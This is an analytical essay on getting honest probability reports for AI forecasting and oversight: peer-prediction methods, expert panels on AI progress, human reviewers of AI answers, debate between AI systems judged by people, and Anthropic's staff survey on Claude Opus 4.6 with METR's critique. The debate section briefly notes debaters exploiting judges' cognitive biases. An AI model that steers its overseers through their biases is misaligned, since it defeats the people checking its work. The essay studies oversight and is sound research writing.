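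Another weakness is that the method can discourage people from reporting private information. Suppose an engineer has seen an unreleased model and believes there is a 90% chance that AI will pass some test this year. If she expects the other group's median to be 60%, she should report 60%, and the organiser doesn't learn what she knows. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams will usually find the information too. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of discovering it, the chance that nobody does is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. However, one person's discovery moves the median only if she convinces much of her team, so the method also requires team members to discuss what they know freely, which they can't do if the information is confidential.

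In the first of their two tests of the method, Karger and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to three groups. One group used reciprocal scoring, another was paid by a proper scoring rule applied to the real outcomes, and a control group had no incentive for accuracy. The first two groups were about equally accurate, with no statistically significant difference, and both were more accurate than the control group. This is good evidence that people who predict their peers still think about the question. But the study had to use questions with real answers, and forecasters can expect careful peers to converge on the truth for such questions.

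In the second study, superforecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021. Nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy the government did not adopt. The forecasts converged. Karger and colleagues used them to rank the policies, and judged that the resulting recommendations agreed well with later research. That agreement is better evidence of accuracy than the convergence, because people who are paid to agree tend to do so whether or not they are right.

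### The Bayesian truth serum

The psychologist and economist Dražen Prelec published another method in 2004, the Bayesian truth serum. It doesn't ask people to guess the majority view, so it can reward someone for an honest minority opinion. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of people will choose each answer. Her score for the answer is

ln(actual share who gave her answer / average predicted share for her answer),

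where the average is a geometric mean. She earns more if her answer turns out to be more common than people predicted. A second score, based on the logarithmic rule, rewards accurate predictions of the shares.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Suppose a panel must say whether a model would deceive its developers in a situation that has not yet arisen. Before forming an opinion, each panelist thinks it equally likely that 60% or 20% of the panel will lean towards yes. A panelist who then leans towards yes thinks the 60% case is three times as likely as the 20% case, so she expects 50% of the panel to lean towards yes. Someone who leans towards no expects 33%. Each therefore thinks the panel as a whole will underestimate how common her own view is.

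If everyone else is honest, the panelist who leans towards yes expects a score of 0.11 for saying yes and −0.19 for saying no. The panelist who leans towards no expects 0.05 for saying no and −0.28 for saying yes. Both expect a higher score for answering honestly, although neither can check the answer.

The proof assumes a large group whose members share the same prior beliefs and all expect the others to be honest. If the panelists have had very different experiences with AI, it is doubtful that they share prior beliefs. Choice matching, a 2019 method by Jakša Cvitanić and colleagues, is simpler to score. Part of a person's score depends on how well the people who gave the same answer as her predicted everyone's answers, so a false answer ties part of her pay to people whose evidence differs from hers. Murphy and colleagues name choice matching and reciprocal scoring as candidates for later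 surveys.

None of these methods can correct a mistake that everyone shares. If a whole panel has read the same misleading test results, its members can answer honestly, predict each other's answers well and collect their prizes while being wrong. Reciprocal scoring can also discourage panelists from reporting a correct minority view. A panelist who has spotted the error will lose money by reporting what she believes unless she expects the other group to have spotted it too.

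### What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"

For one question in the first survey, the institute asked respondents to forecast the panel's own future opinion. It described three scenarios for AI ability at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI can write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outperform any freelance software engineer and complete years of research in days, weeks or months. Respondents forecast what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched reality. The institute will determine the answer by asking the panel to vote in December 2030.

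The experts' average answer for "rapid" was 23%. In the first release of their paper, Murphy and colleagues reported this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. In a footnote, they described the question in yet another way, as the probability that panelists would choose each scenario.

Yarrow Bouchard, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the discrepancy. Another member, who writes as titotal, explained it in a post on the forum and pointed out that the report had mixed up three questions:

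- How likely is it that progress will be rapid?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"?

A consistent person can give a different answer to each of these questions. If she is certain that 40% of the panel will choose "rapid" and 60% "moderate", she will answer 40% to the last question and zero to the second. The institute can't learn from either answer how likely she thinks rapid progress is.

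In titotal's example, an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she thinks there is a 90% chance that the panel will choose "rapid". If it doesn't, she thinks there is still a 20% chance that the panel will mistakenly choose "rapid". Her probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 0.361,

or 36%. This doesn't require her to think the panel is biased towards "rapid". If she puts the chance of a mistake at 10% either way, she should answer 28%.

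The same arithmetic can recover an expert's own probability of rapid progress from her answer. If an expert with the first set of views answered 23%, her own probability would be (0.23 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20), or about 4%. If she instead assumed a 10% chance of a mistake either way, it would be about 16%. The published average is therefore compatible with quite different beliefs about AI, depending on how far the experts trust the panel.

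The question that panelists actually received asked for a share of people, which adds a further complication. Suppose there are 57 panelists, and the expert expects 49 of them to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 13 if it isn't. With a 23% chance of rapid progress, the mean is about 21 people, or 37% of the panel. (titotal's post gives 20 people and 35%.) The median is 13 people, or 23%. According to titotal, the institute scores this question by squared error, so answering 37% pays best.

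Probably few panelists did this calculation. The question and its scenarios fill more than three pages, and readers have to give most of their attention to the scenarios. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, wrote on the forum that he had misread the question. If the institute's own researchers described it in three ways, other panelists probably made similar mistakes, and nobody can now separate their answers from the rest. The institute had already dropped another question, about AI in schools, because panelists interpreted it in opposite ways.

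Murphy and Ezra Karger, who also led the work on reciprocal scoring, discussed the criticism with titotal and defended the question. In 2030 people may disagree about which scenario came true, so a forecast of the world itself could not be scored, but a forecast of a vote can be. Karger also argued that it is useful to separate a panelist's own view from the expert group's, because a panelist who will say "rapid" whatever happens can still give an informative forecast of what everyone else will say. The report's five main findings also each rest on several pieces of evidence, so a mistake about one question does not overturn them.

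The first argument is a good reason to include the vote. But as titotal replied, a single answer can't separate a view about AI from a view about the panel. Someone who expects half the panel to choose "rapid" may think rapid progress has a 50% chance, or that panelists will vote at random. The institute also needs a direct question, even if it can't pay for the answer. It had asked one about AI's impact by 2040 in the same survey. titotal suggests asking for the probability of each scenario, then the chance that it will be the panel's most common choice, and then the share of panelists who will recognise rapid progress if it happens.

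The institute corrected the passage in the paper to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". The comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, record the same change to the post. The description now matches the question, but readers cannot tell from it which question each panelist had in mind.

Bouchard also objected to the scenarios. Even the slow scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. A panelist who expected less than that still had to choose "slow". The first release nevertheless described the experts' 28% for "slow" as the chance that progress would level off near its current state.

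In the eighth survey, the institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. It defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. The median expert answered 80%. This probability is easier to interpret than an expected share of votes, but it still depends on both what the expert thinks about AI and how she thinks the panel will judge it.

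### How earlier forecasts of AI benchmarks fared

The institute has a longer record from its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts between June and October 2022. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, but participants still greatly underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the results that AI achieved, from Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* *forecasting tournament?*

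| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions on academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these are the probabilities that AI would do at least as well as it did, a calibrated forecaster's would average about 50% over many unrelated questions. The superforecasters' average was far lower. But all four results depend on progress in language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

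Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the group's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Participants who were more accurate in the short run did not hold consistently different views about long-term risks, so the institute can't yet use these results to decide whose forecasts for 2100 to trust.

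The newer panel has made similar errors. In its fourth survey, in late 2025, experts forecast the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, years earlier than the median forecast. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five of 15 problems, so the jump was smaller than it looks in percentages.

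In the eighth survey, panelists predicted the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median answers were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Todd (2026) reviews 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less.

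Peer-based scoring would have rewarded this mistake in 2022. Suppose a forecaster believed there was a 30% chance of the Olympiad gold medal. If her penalty were the squared distance from the superforecasters' 2.3%, she would have received 0.08 for reporting her belief and zero for copying them. If it were the squared distance from the actual outcome, she would have received 0.49 for reporting her belief and 0.95 for copying them.

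## Reviewers who state how likely an AI's answer is to be right

A company could score a reviewer's estimate of how likely an AI's answer is to be right without waiting years, as it would for a forecast about 2040. But it would need to know the right answer, and then it would seldom need the reviewer. This problem arises in many oversight processes where an AI checks claims, reads scans or answers customers, and the company wants to know which answers it can accept and which a person should check first. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied this choice in a fact-checking experiment. They already had the right answers, so they could pay every reviewer for accuracy.

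### What the reviewers saw and earned

In the first stage, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, about 65% of which were true. The screen showed the statement, an AI's probability that it was true, a link to a Google search and a slider for the reviewer's own probability. A report above 50% counted as "true" and any other report as "false". The reviewer then saw the right answer.

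The AI was GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers took the probabilities it gave to the words "true" and "false", calibrated them, and told reviewers that the probabilities were calibrated.

Each correct classification earned 35 cents. Reviewers could also win $20 in a lottery, with better odds for more accurate probabilities, following Hossain and Okui's method. They had to click a button to see the full rule. Honesty is the best strategy under both payments, but the incentives differ in strength. A reviewer who is 60% sure that a statement is true loses 7 cents on average by reporting less than 50%. If the lottery odds were the average quadratic score over the 30 statements, misreporting by ten points without crossing 50% would cost her two thirds of a cent on average.

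Reviewers classified 73.5% of the statements correctly. They would have got 73.3% right by following the AI, but reviewers and the AI did well on different statements. When the AI's probability was 50%, reviewers were right 62% of the time. When the probability was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than the AI alone, so they must have given its assessment too little weight.

Reviewers also spent less time checking when the AI was confident. They took 47 seconds per statement on average, and about 40% less time when the AI was certain than when it was at 50%. The payment encourages this, because a check that settles the question adds 17.5 cents to the expected bonus when the AI's stated probability is 50%, but 1.75 cents when it is 95%. The lottery also rewards checking less when the AI is confident.

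The lost effort did only modest harm. The researchers estimate that seeing the AI's assessment made reviewers' own evidence point to the right answer 2.7 percentage points less often when the AI put the chance of truth below 25%.

### Which statements to leave to the AI

Let θ be the AI's probability that a statement is true, and V(θ) the share of such statements that reviewers classify correctly when they see θ. The AI alone is right with probability θ or 1 − θ, whichever is larger. The company should let the AI decide when that probability exceeds V(θ), and otherwise ask a person. Agarwal and colleagues concluded from the first stage that people should decide when θ is between 33% and 69%, and they tested this on 2,000 new participants.

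| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without seeing the AI's assessment | 68.9% |
| People, seeing the AI's assessment | 72.3% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people who don't see its assessment | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people who see its assessment | 74.9% |

The last two rows do not differ significantly. People improved the results by taking over the uncertain statements, but seeing the AI's assessment of those statements hardly helped them.

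This method is robust to many biased reports, because V(θ) depends only on which side of 50% a report falls. A reviewer who shades 80% to 70% changes nothing. A report of exactly 50% does matter, because it counts as "false". The first-stage estimate was that reviewers who saw an AI probability of 65% were right 67.3% of the time, so people should decide those statements. Suppose one reviewer in ten had instead written 50% without thinking, and so been right only 35% of the time. The group's accuracy would have been

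0.9 × 67.3% + 0.1 × 35% = 64.1%,

and the company would have handed these statements to the AI, although attentive reviewers beat it.

Biased reports do more damage if the company uses the number itself. Suppose it accepts an answer when a reviewer is at least 90% sure and sends the rest to a specialist. If reviewers shaded their reports towards 50% as much as Danz and colleagues' fully informed participants did, they would report a belief of 95% as 82%, and the company would send the specialist answers it should have accepted. Overconfident reports lead the company to accept wrong answers. In the fact-checking experiment, 16% of the statements that reviewers called certainly true were false, and 29% of those they called certainly false were true.

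A company with enough past cases can correct for this by treating a report of 100% as 84%. Agarwal and colleagues made a similar correction when they fitted a formula that combined each reviewer's number with the AI's. The formula classified 75.3% of statements correctly, barely more than the best policy in the table. They also warn that reviewers might exaggerate if they knew a system would combine their reports with the AI's, and a correction based on old reports would then be wrong.

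The researchers repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web access. The model alone was right on 86.4% of statements. The best policy would send people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and raise accuracy only to 86.7%. This assumes that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. At this level of accuracy, the answer key is also a problem. The researchers examined 20 statements on which the model disagreed with the key and found the key wrong or ambiguous on 12.

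### Overconfidence or distrust of the AI

Reviewers might have given the AI too little weight because they distrusted it or because they trusted themselves too much. Agarwal and colleagues favour the second explanation. One of their estimates has the form

log-odds of the report = 0.8 × log-odds from the AI + 1.6 × log-odds from the reviewer's own evidence.

Someone who combined two independent sources correctly would give each a weight of 1. Reviewers give the AI a little too little weight and their own evidence much too much. In a more flexible version of the model, correcting the overconfidence in their own evidence raises accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, and correcting the underweighting of the AI raises it by 0.1.

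However, this diagnosis depends on the exact probabilities that reviewers reported, and the payment gave them little incentive to report these accurately. Suppose they decided which side of 50% they were on and then moved the slider too far, so that a belief of 70% became a report of 80%. Correcting for this divides both weights by 1.6, which leaves 0.5 for the AI and 1.0 for the reviewer's own evidence. These reviewers would have the right confidence in themselves and too little in the AI, yet they would classify every statement the same way. The classifications are therefore good evidence that reviewers underweighted the AI relative to their own evidence, but they can't show whether reviewers trusted themselves too much, the AI too little, or both.

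In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) asked 732 people to judge whether the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. Among people of equal ability, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more from an AI's help. Improving this calibration by one standard deviation raised the benefit by 20%. This result, too, relies on the numbers people reported.

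### Judges who listen to a debate

Some questions are too hard for a reviewer to check. One proposal is to have two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges, in the hope that each exposes the other's false claims. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, mainly with human debaters because the AI of the time argued poorly.

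Nineteen people at New York University, most of them competitive debaters, took turns as debaters and judges. The questions were about science fiction stories that only the debaters had read. Each debater defended one of two answers and could show the judge short quotations from the story. After each round, the judge stated how likely each answer was to be right, as a probability, and chose whether to continue the debate. In a comparison format called consultancy, the judge questioned a single expert, who argued for the right answer half the time.

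Judges were right in 84% of the human debates and 74% of the human consultancies. They were still overconfident near the top of the confidence scale. When they were at least 95% sure after a human debate, they were right 88% of the time.

The judge's score was

log₂(r) − 0.05t,

where r is the probability she finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times she continued. Judges earned an hourly wage whatever their score, but a leaderboard ranked them by their average. A judge who said 50% at once would have scored −1. The average was −0.89 for human debates, −1.24 for human consultancies, and −1.20 and −1.16 for debates and consultancies with GPT-4. By this measure, only the debates between people were worth the judge's time.

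### When to stop listening

The score adds a penalty to the logarithmic rule, under which an honest report has the best expected score. The penalty doesn't depend on the report, so if the judge believes that answer A is right with probability p, her best final report for it is still p, whatever her plan for when to stop.

The charge does affect when she should stop. With an honest report, her expected score before the charge is −H(p), where

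H(p) = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

measures her uncertainty in bits. Another round is worth its cost if she expects it to lower H by more than 0.05 on average. At 90%, H is 0.469. If she thinks the next round will move her to 95% with probability 0.8 and to 70% with probability 0.2, she expects H to fall to 0.405 and should continue. If she expects to end up at 92% or 88% with equal probability, H falls by only 0.003 and she should stop. Above about 99.4%, she should stop even if the next round would reveal the answer for certain.

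Michael and colleagues set the charge for another round so that a judge at 90% would gain from continuing even if her confidence rose by only two points. That rise is worth 0.067, which does exceed the charge. But a judge with coherent beliefs can't expect her confidence to rise on average, because if she did, she would already be more confident. The rule therefore gives her less incentive to continue than they intended. In a third of the wrong verdicts in human debates, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing her mind. Michael and colleagues suspect that the effort of another round, which they had not accounted for, deterred judges from continuing. The weaker incentive may also have contributed.

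The paper also says that judges have no reason to misreport the probabilities they state before their final report. Its proof doesn't establish this, because only the final report is scored and the debaters see the earlier ones. A judge who is 85% sure might say 55% to make both sides produce better evidence. The calibration curves use reports from all rounds, so they could include such misreports.

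Later experiments use AI debaters. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) looked at claims about COVID-19, on which judges already had strong opinions. Human judges who heard debates were right 70.1% of the time, compared with 78.5% for language models playing such people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) covered unfamiliar science and technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not help.

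Carro and colleagues asked judges to rate their confidence from 0, "not at all confident", to 100, "extremely confident". A judge with no idea which of two answers is right might honestly write 0, although she gives each a 50% chance, so the ratings are not probabilities and a scoring rule for probabilities would not fit them. They still helped to identify the verdicts more likely to be right. In a pool of judges who had read debates, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 75% of those with a confidence of 85 or more.

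Such sorting can fail when a debater exploits the judge's biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and those who answered 6 or 7 were right less than half the time. More confident judges were also somewhat more likely to choose the side the bias favoured. A company that accepted only confident verdicts would gain nothing in such cases, even if every judge reported their confidence honestly.

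### Paying on audited answers

In all these experiments, the researchers had an answer key. A company usually has to pay an expert to establish the truth, so it can afford to check only a sample of answers. It can still reward honest reports by choosing the sample at random. If it audits each answer with probability q and pays B dollars times the quadratic score on audited answers, a reviewer's expected pay is qB times her expected score. She still maximizes her expected pay by reporting honestly, and the company can make up for a low audit rate with a larger B.

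Caplin and colleagues paid in much the same way, although they knew all the ages. They drew one of the 160 photographs at random and used the binarized rule to award a $5 prize. They didn't raise the prize to make up for scoring only one photograph, so misreporting by ten points on one photograph cost about a thirtieth of a cent on average.

If the chance of an audit depends on the reviewer's report, the payment must correct for it. Suppose the company audits every answer that a reviewer rates below 50% and one in ten of the others, and pays up to a dollar for each audited report. A reviewer who thinks an answer has a 60% chance of being right expects 7.6 cents if she reports 60% and about 75 cents if she reports 49%. The company can fix this by dividing each payment by the chance of the audit, so that the one-in-ten audits pay up to $10. This correction doesn't work if the company learns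 whether an answer was right only when a customer complains about a wrong one, because every answer it scores is then wrong and reviewers do best to report 0%.

Auditors also make mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues reviewed 50 statements from their database and disagreed with the recorded answer in three cases. A reviewer is forecasting the auditor's verdict, so if auditors are wrong 6% of the time, she should report about 85% when she is 90% sure that an answer is right.

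The audits should include answers that the AI handled without a reviewer. Otherwise the company can't tell whether the AI is still calibrated when it is confident. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites automated judges' confident errors as a reason not to let any of them decide consequential matters alone.

### What it takes to make checking worthwhile

An honest reviewer may still know very little. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Some approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from their angle it seemed to be holding it. A larger bonus would not have helped them, since the video didn't show whether the hand was holding the ball.

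A reviewer can often find out whether an answer is right, but doing so takes work. If an AI is right 80% of the time and she writes 80% for every answer without checking any of them, she is honest and perfectly calibrated, but the company learns nothing about which answers are wrong. Peer-based resolution doesn't solve this, because reviewers who all write 80% will agree with one another.

Suppose that checking an answer takes four minutes, which the reviewer values at $1, and that it always reveals the truth. Without checking, her best report is p, the AI's usual success rate, and her expected quadratic score is 1 − p(1 − p). With checking, it is 1. For a risk-neutral reviewer, checking therefore pays if

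q × B × p(1 − p) ≥ $1.

With p = 80% and one answer in ten audited, the top payment B must be at least 1/(0.1 × 0.16) = $62.50.

| Share of answers audited | Top payment if the AI is right 80% of the time | If it is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| All | $6.25 | $21 |
| One in ten | $62.50 | $211 |
| One in a hundred | $625 | $2,105 |

As the AI improves, it takes a larger payment to get the reviewer to check its answers, because she can earn nearly the full amount by trusting the AI. An imperfect check also requires a larger payment. If it catches three quarters of the wrong answers and never rejects a right one, the payment needed rises from $62.50 to about $89. A risk-averse reviewer needs still more, because checking takes certain effort for an uncertain reward. Paying her in lottery tickets would keep her report honest but wouldn't remove her reluctance to do the check.

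The quadratic rule is also an expensive way to get reviewers to check answers. With a maximum payment of $62.50 and one audit in ten, a reviewer who checks everything earns an average of $6.25 per answer, while one who checks nothing earns $5.25. The company could instead ask her just to pass or reject each answer. On audited answers, it would pay $50 for rejecting a wrong one, $12.50 for passing a right one, and nothing for a mistake. If the AI is right 80% of the time, a reviewer who checks earns an average of $20 per audited answer, while one who doesn't earns $10 whether she passes everything or rejects everything. With one audit in ten, checking still earns her an extra dollar per answer, but the company pays her only $2 per answer instead of $6.25. Liu and Saona found that this kind of rule was best for encouraging research. However, the company learns only whether she thinks an answer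 is more or less than 80% likely to be right.

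## Anthropic's staff survey on what Claude Opus 4.6 could do

A company can pay its reviewers for accuracy if it has audited answers to check them against. Anthropic had no such answers when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and had to judge whether the model could do the job of one of its junior researchers. It asked sixteen members of its technical staff, and their answers became its main evidence that the model could not yet automate AI research.

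Anthropic's safety policy had set a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. The concern was that such models might speed up AI development until the company could no longer assess the risks in time. Anthropic had automated tests with cut-offs below which a model was clearly not capable enough to cross the threshold. In the system card, the report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of these tests, meaning that it scored too high for them to rule out that it had crossed the threshold. On one set of research tasks, it scored 0.612 against a cut-off of 0.6. On another task, it made a piece of code run 427 times faster, and Anthropic equated a 300-fold gain with about forty hours of expert work.

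### The question and the answers

Anthropic asked the sixteen staff members whether Opus 4.6 had a more than 50% chance of becoming a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding. Scaffolding is the software that gives a model instructions, memory and access to other programs.

Eleven people called this unlikely, three called it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Several of the last five gave other answers inconsistent with this view, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold or was more pessimistic on reflection.

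| | First answers | Anthropic's count after follow-up | METR's count after follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely or already possible | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlikely | 11 | 16 | 15 |
| Never answered directly | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic relied on its staff because it thought that watching how a model changes real research could be more accurate than any fixed set of tasks. It drew participants from general research and infrastructure roles because the heaviest users' work might be unusually easy to automate, though it conceded that people with little experience of a model can't judge it well. It also had other evidence, including many real tasks that the model had failed but a junior researcher would have found straightforward.

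In the system card, Anthropic called the case that the model had not crossed the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model". It also published a separate report on the risk of sabotage, as the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also dated February, gave the count after the follow-up but left out the first answers. It concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was "very low".

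### METR's objections

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the risk report and published two versions of its review in May. The original assessed the report as METR had received it. The other version, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, assumed that Anthropic would make two corrections. The first concerned the sixteenth respondent, who had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no and had told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". The second concerned the word "modest", which described the scaffolding improvements in the survey but was missing from the risk report. Its omission made the staff seem to have ruled out more than they had.

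METR considered the answer options a more serious problem. The lowest available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% ticked the same box as someone who put it at 45%. A cut-off at 50% suits a decision in which both mistakes are equally costly. If failing to prepare for a capable model costs L and preparing for one that never comes costs C, a company should prepare when the probability p satisfies

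p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C/(C + L).

If failing to prepare is nine times as bad as preparing unnecessarily, Anthropic should prepare at any probability above 10%. It can't tell from sixteen honest answers of "unlikely" whether the staff's probabilities were above or below 10%.

METR also objected to the survey's framing, which it thought might steer people towards lower estimates. The title referred to the safety level that the threshold would trigger, the opening line described the survey as a main input for ruling that level "out or in", and the questions in the key table were about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought that following up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk might have the same effect. It had seen only summaries of those conversations, and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

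Following up only with people who ticked "likely" lowers the count even if nobody feels pressure to change their answer. Suppose four of sixteen people think replacement is likely and twelve don't, and a quarter of each group ticks the wrong box. Six people then tick "likely", three of them by mistake. Contacting only these six corrects the three mistakes and lowers the count to three. Contacting all sixteen would also correct the one mistaken "unlikely", bringing the count to four.

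The sample was also small. If 10% of all technical staff thought replacement likely, a random sample of sixteen would still include none of them about 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶). The survey is therefore limited evidence of opinion at Anthropic, and even weaker evidence about the model, because colleagues who share the same experience can make the same mistake.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. With only the risk report's evidence, it would probably have disagreed. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but did not, and it redacted nothing.

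### The survey as a forecast

The survey asked for a forecast, so the assumptions behind scoring rules apply to it. Anthropic describes no payment for accuracy, so staff presumably earned the same whether or not they answered carefully. The only consequence that depended on the answer was a follow-up conversation, which someone who was 55% sure that the model would qualify could avoid by ticking "unlikely". The conversation would be a very small inconvenience, but no reward for accuracy offset it.

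Anthropic also had an interest in the result, and the respondents may have had one too, through shares or pride in the model. Wanting stricter safeguards would raise their estimates, while wanting to avoid extra work or delay would lower them. Respondents might also have considered how their answers would look to colleagues, because Anthropic could see who had given which answer, as shown by its contacting five of them.

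AI R&D-4 required a certain level of security, which already covered Opus 4.6, and a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risks of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic prepared that case regardless of the survey, so a respondent who knew this had less reason to think that her answer would create work or delay the release.

The worst problem is that nobody could settle whether the model "could be made into" a drop-in replacement without trying to make it into one, and Anthropic named no test that such a replacement would have to pass. By early May, when the three months were up, Anthropic had published system cards for two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, so it had little reason to keep improving the tools around Opus 4.6. The follow-up conversations also revealed that some respondents had been forecasting a different threshold, which suggests that the question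 was vague.

A scorable question would have to be narrower. Anthropic could collect twenty week-long assignments written for new researchers, fix the date and the scaffolding, run the model once on each, and have reviewers grade the results without knowing who did the work. Each respondent would state the probability that a randomly drawn assignment passes. If the company paid by the binarized rule with a $1,000 prize, misreporting by ten percentage points would cost a respondent $10 on average. But passing assignments is only part of a researcher's job, and a company might well prefer a vaguer question that covers the whole job.

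METR's recommendations were simpler and required no payment. It suggested that the survey offer an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or let respondents choose any percentage. It also suggested surveying more people, using neutral wording, and describing how long each person had used the model.

### The case for asking experts without paying them

The people who know most about an unreleased model usually work for its developer. Surveying disinterested outsiders instead would remove one source of bias but lose most of that knowledge. Paying employees for accuracy might not help much either. Experiments by Danz and colleagues and by Burdea and Woon suggest that payment can make people think harder about a difficult question, but that showing them the details of the incentives can make their reports less truthful. A prize of a few dollars would also mean little to a well-paid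 engineer with shares in the company.

Much of the survey's value came from answers that no scoring rule could have rewarded. Staff wrote that Opus 4.6 had the "raw power" for junior research but lacked taste, struggled to revise its plans and lost track of large codebases. Other researchers can check these statements against examples and use them to see what would have to change before the model could do the job.

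The follow-up also let Anthropic catch misreadings that would otherwise have stayed in the results, as happened with the Forecasting Research Institute's question about "rapid" progress. Anthropic could have avoided the bias and still caught the misreadings by asking an outside organisation to question all sixteen respondents, and by publishing both sets of answers wherever it used the result.

All this supports asking staff for unpaid estimates as one source of evidence among several, but not basing a "very low" risk rating mainly on sixteen responses choosing an option that covers everything up to 50%. Even honest staff may misjudge how much a model helps them.

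### Self-reported and measured speed-ups

The same sixteen people estimated how much Opus 4.6 raised their productivity. Their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or twice as much work in the same time. METR doubted that people are calibrated on such questions because of a randomised trial it ran in 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

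That trial also had sixteen participants, all experienced programmers. They worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they had contributed to for about five years on average. METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. The programmers predicted the tools' effect beforehand and estimated it afterwards, and METR also asked outside experts for predictions.

| | Change in time per task with AI |
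|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | −38% |
| Developers' prediction | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

AI slowed the developers down, but after months of experience they still believed it had sped them up. They had no obvious reason to lie, so this looks like an honest mistake. Paying them for accuracy might have led them to track their hours, but it would not have corrected the estimate of anyone who just reported an impression.

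The developers thought tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI, but the tasks actually took 1.19 times as long, so their estimate was off by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's median respondent made the same error, her true gain would be about 34% instead of 100%. Anthropic's respondents were different people using a much better model, so their error could be smaller or larger.

METR's later data also show why the 2025 result can't be assumed to still hold. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less. Both margins of error were wide enough to include no effect. METR reported in February 2026 that it no longer trusted the design, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had not submitted tasks they didn't want to do without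 it. Those were probably the tasks on which AI helped most, so the measured speed-up was probably too low. The randomisation was still sound for the tasks that developers submitted, but these were no longer typical of their work.

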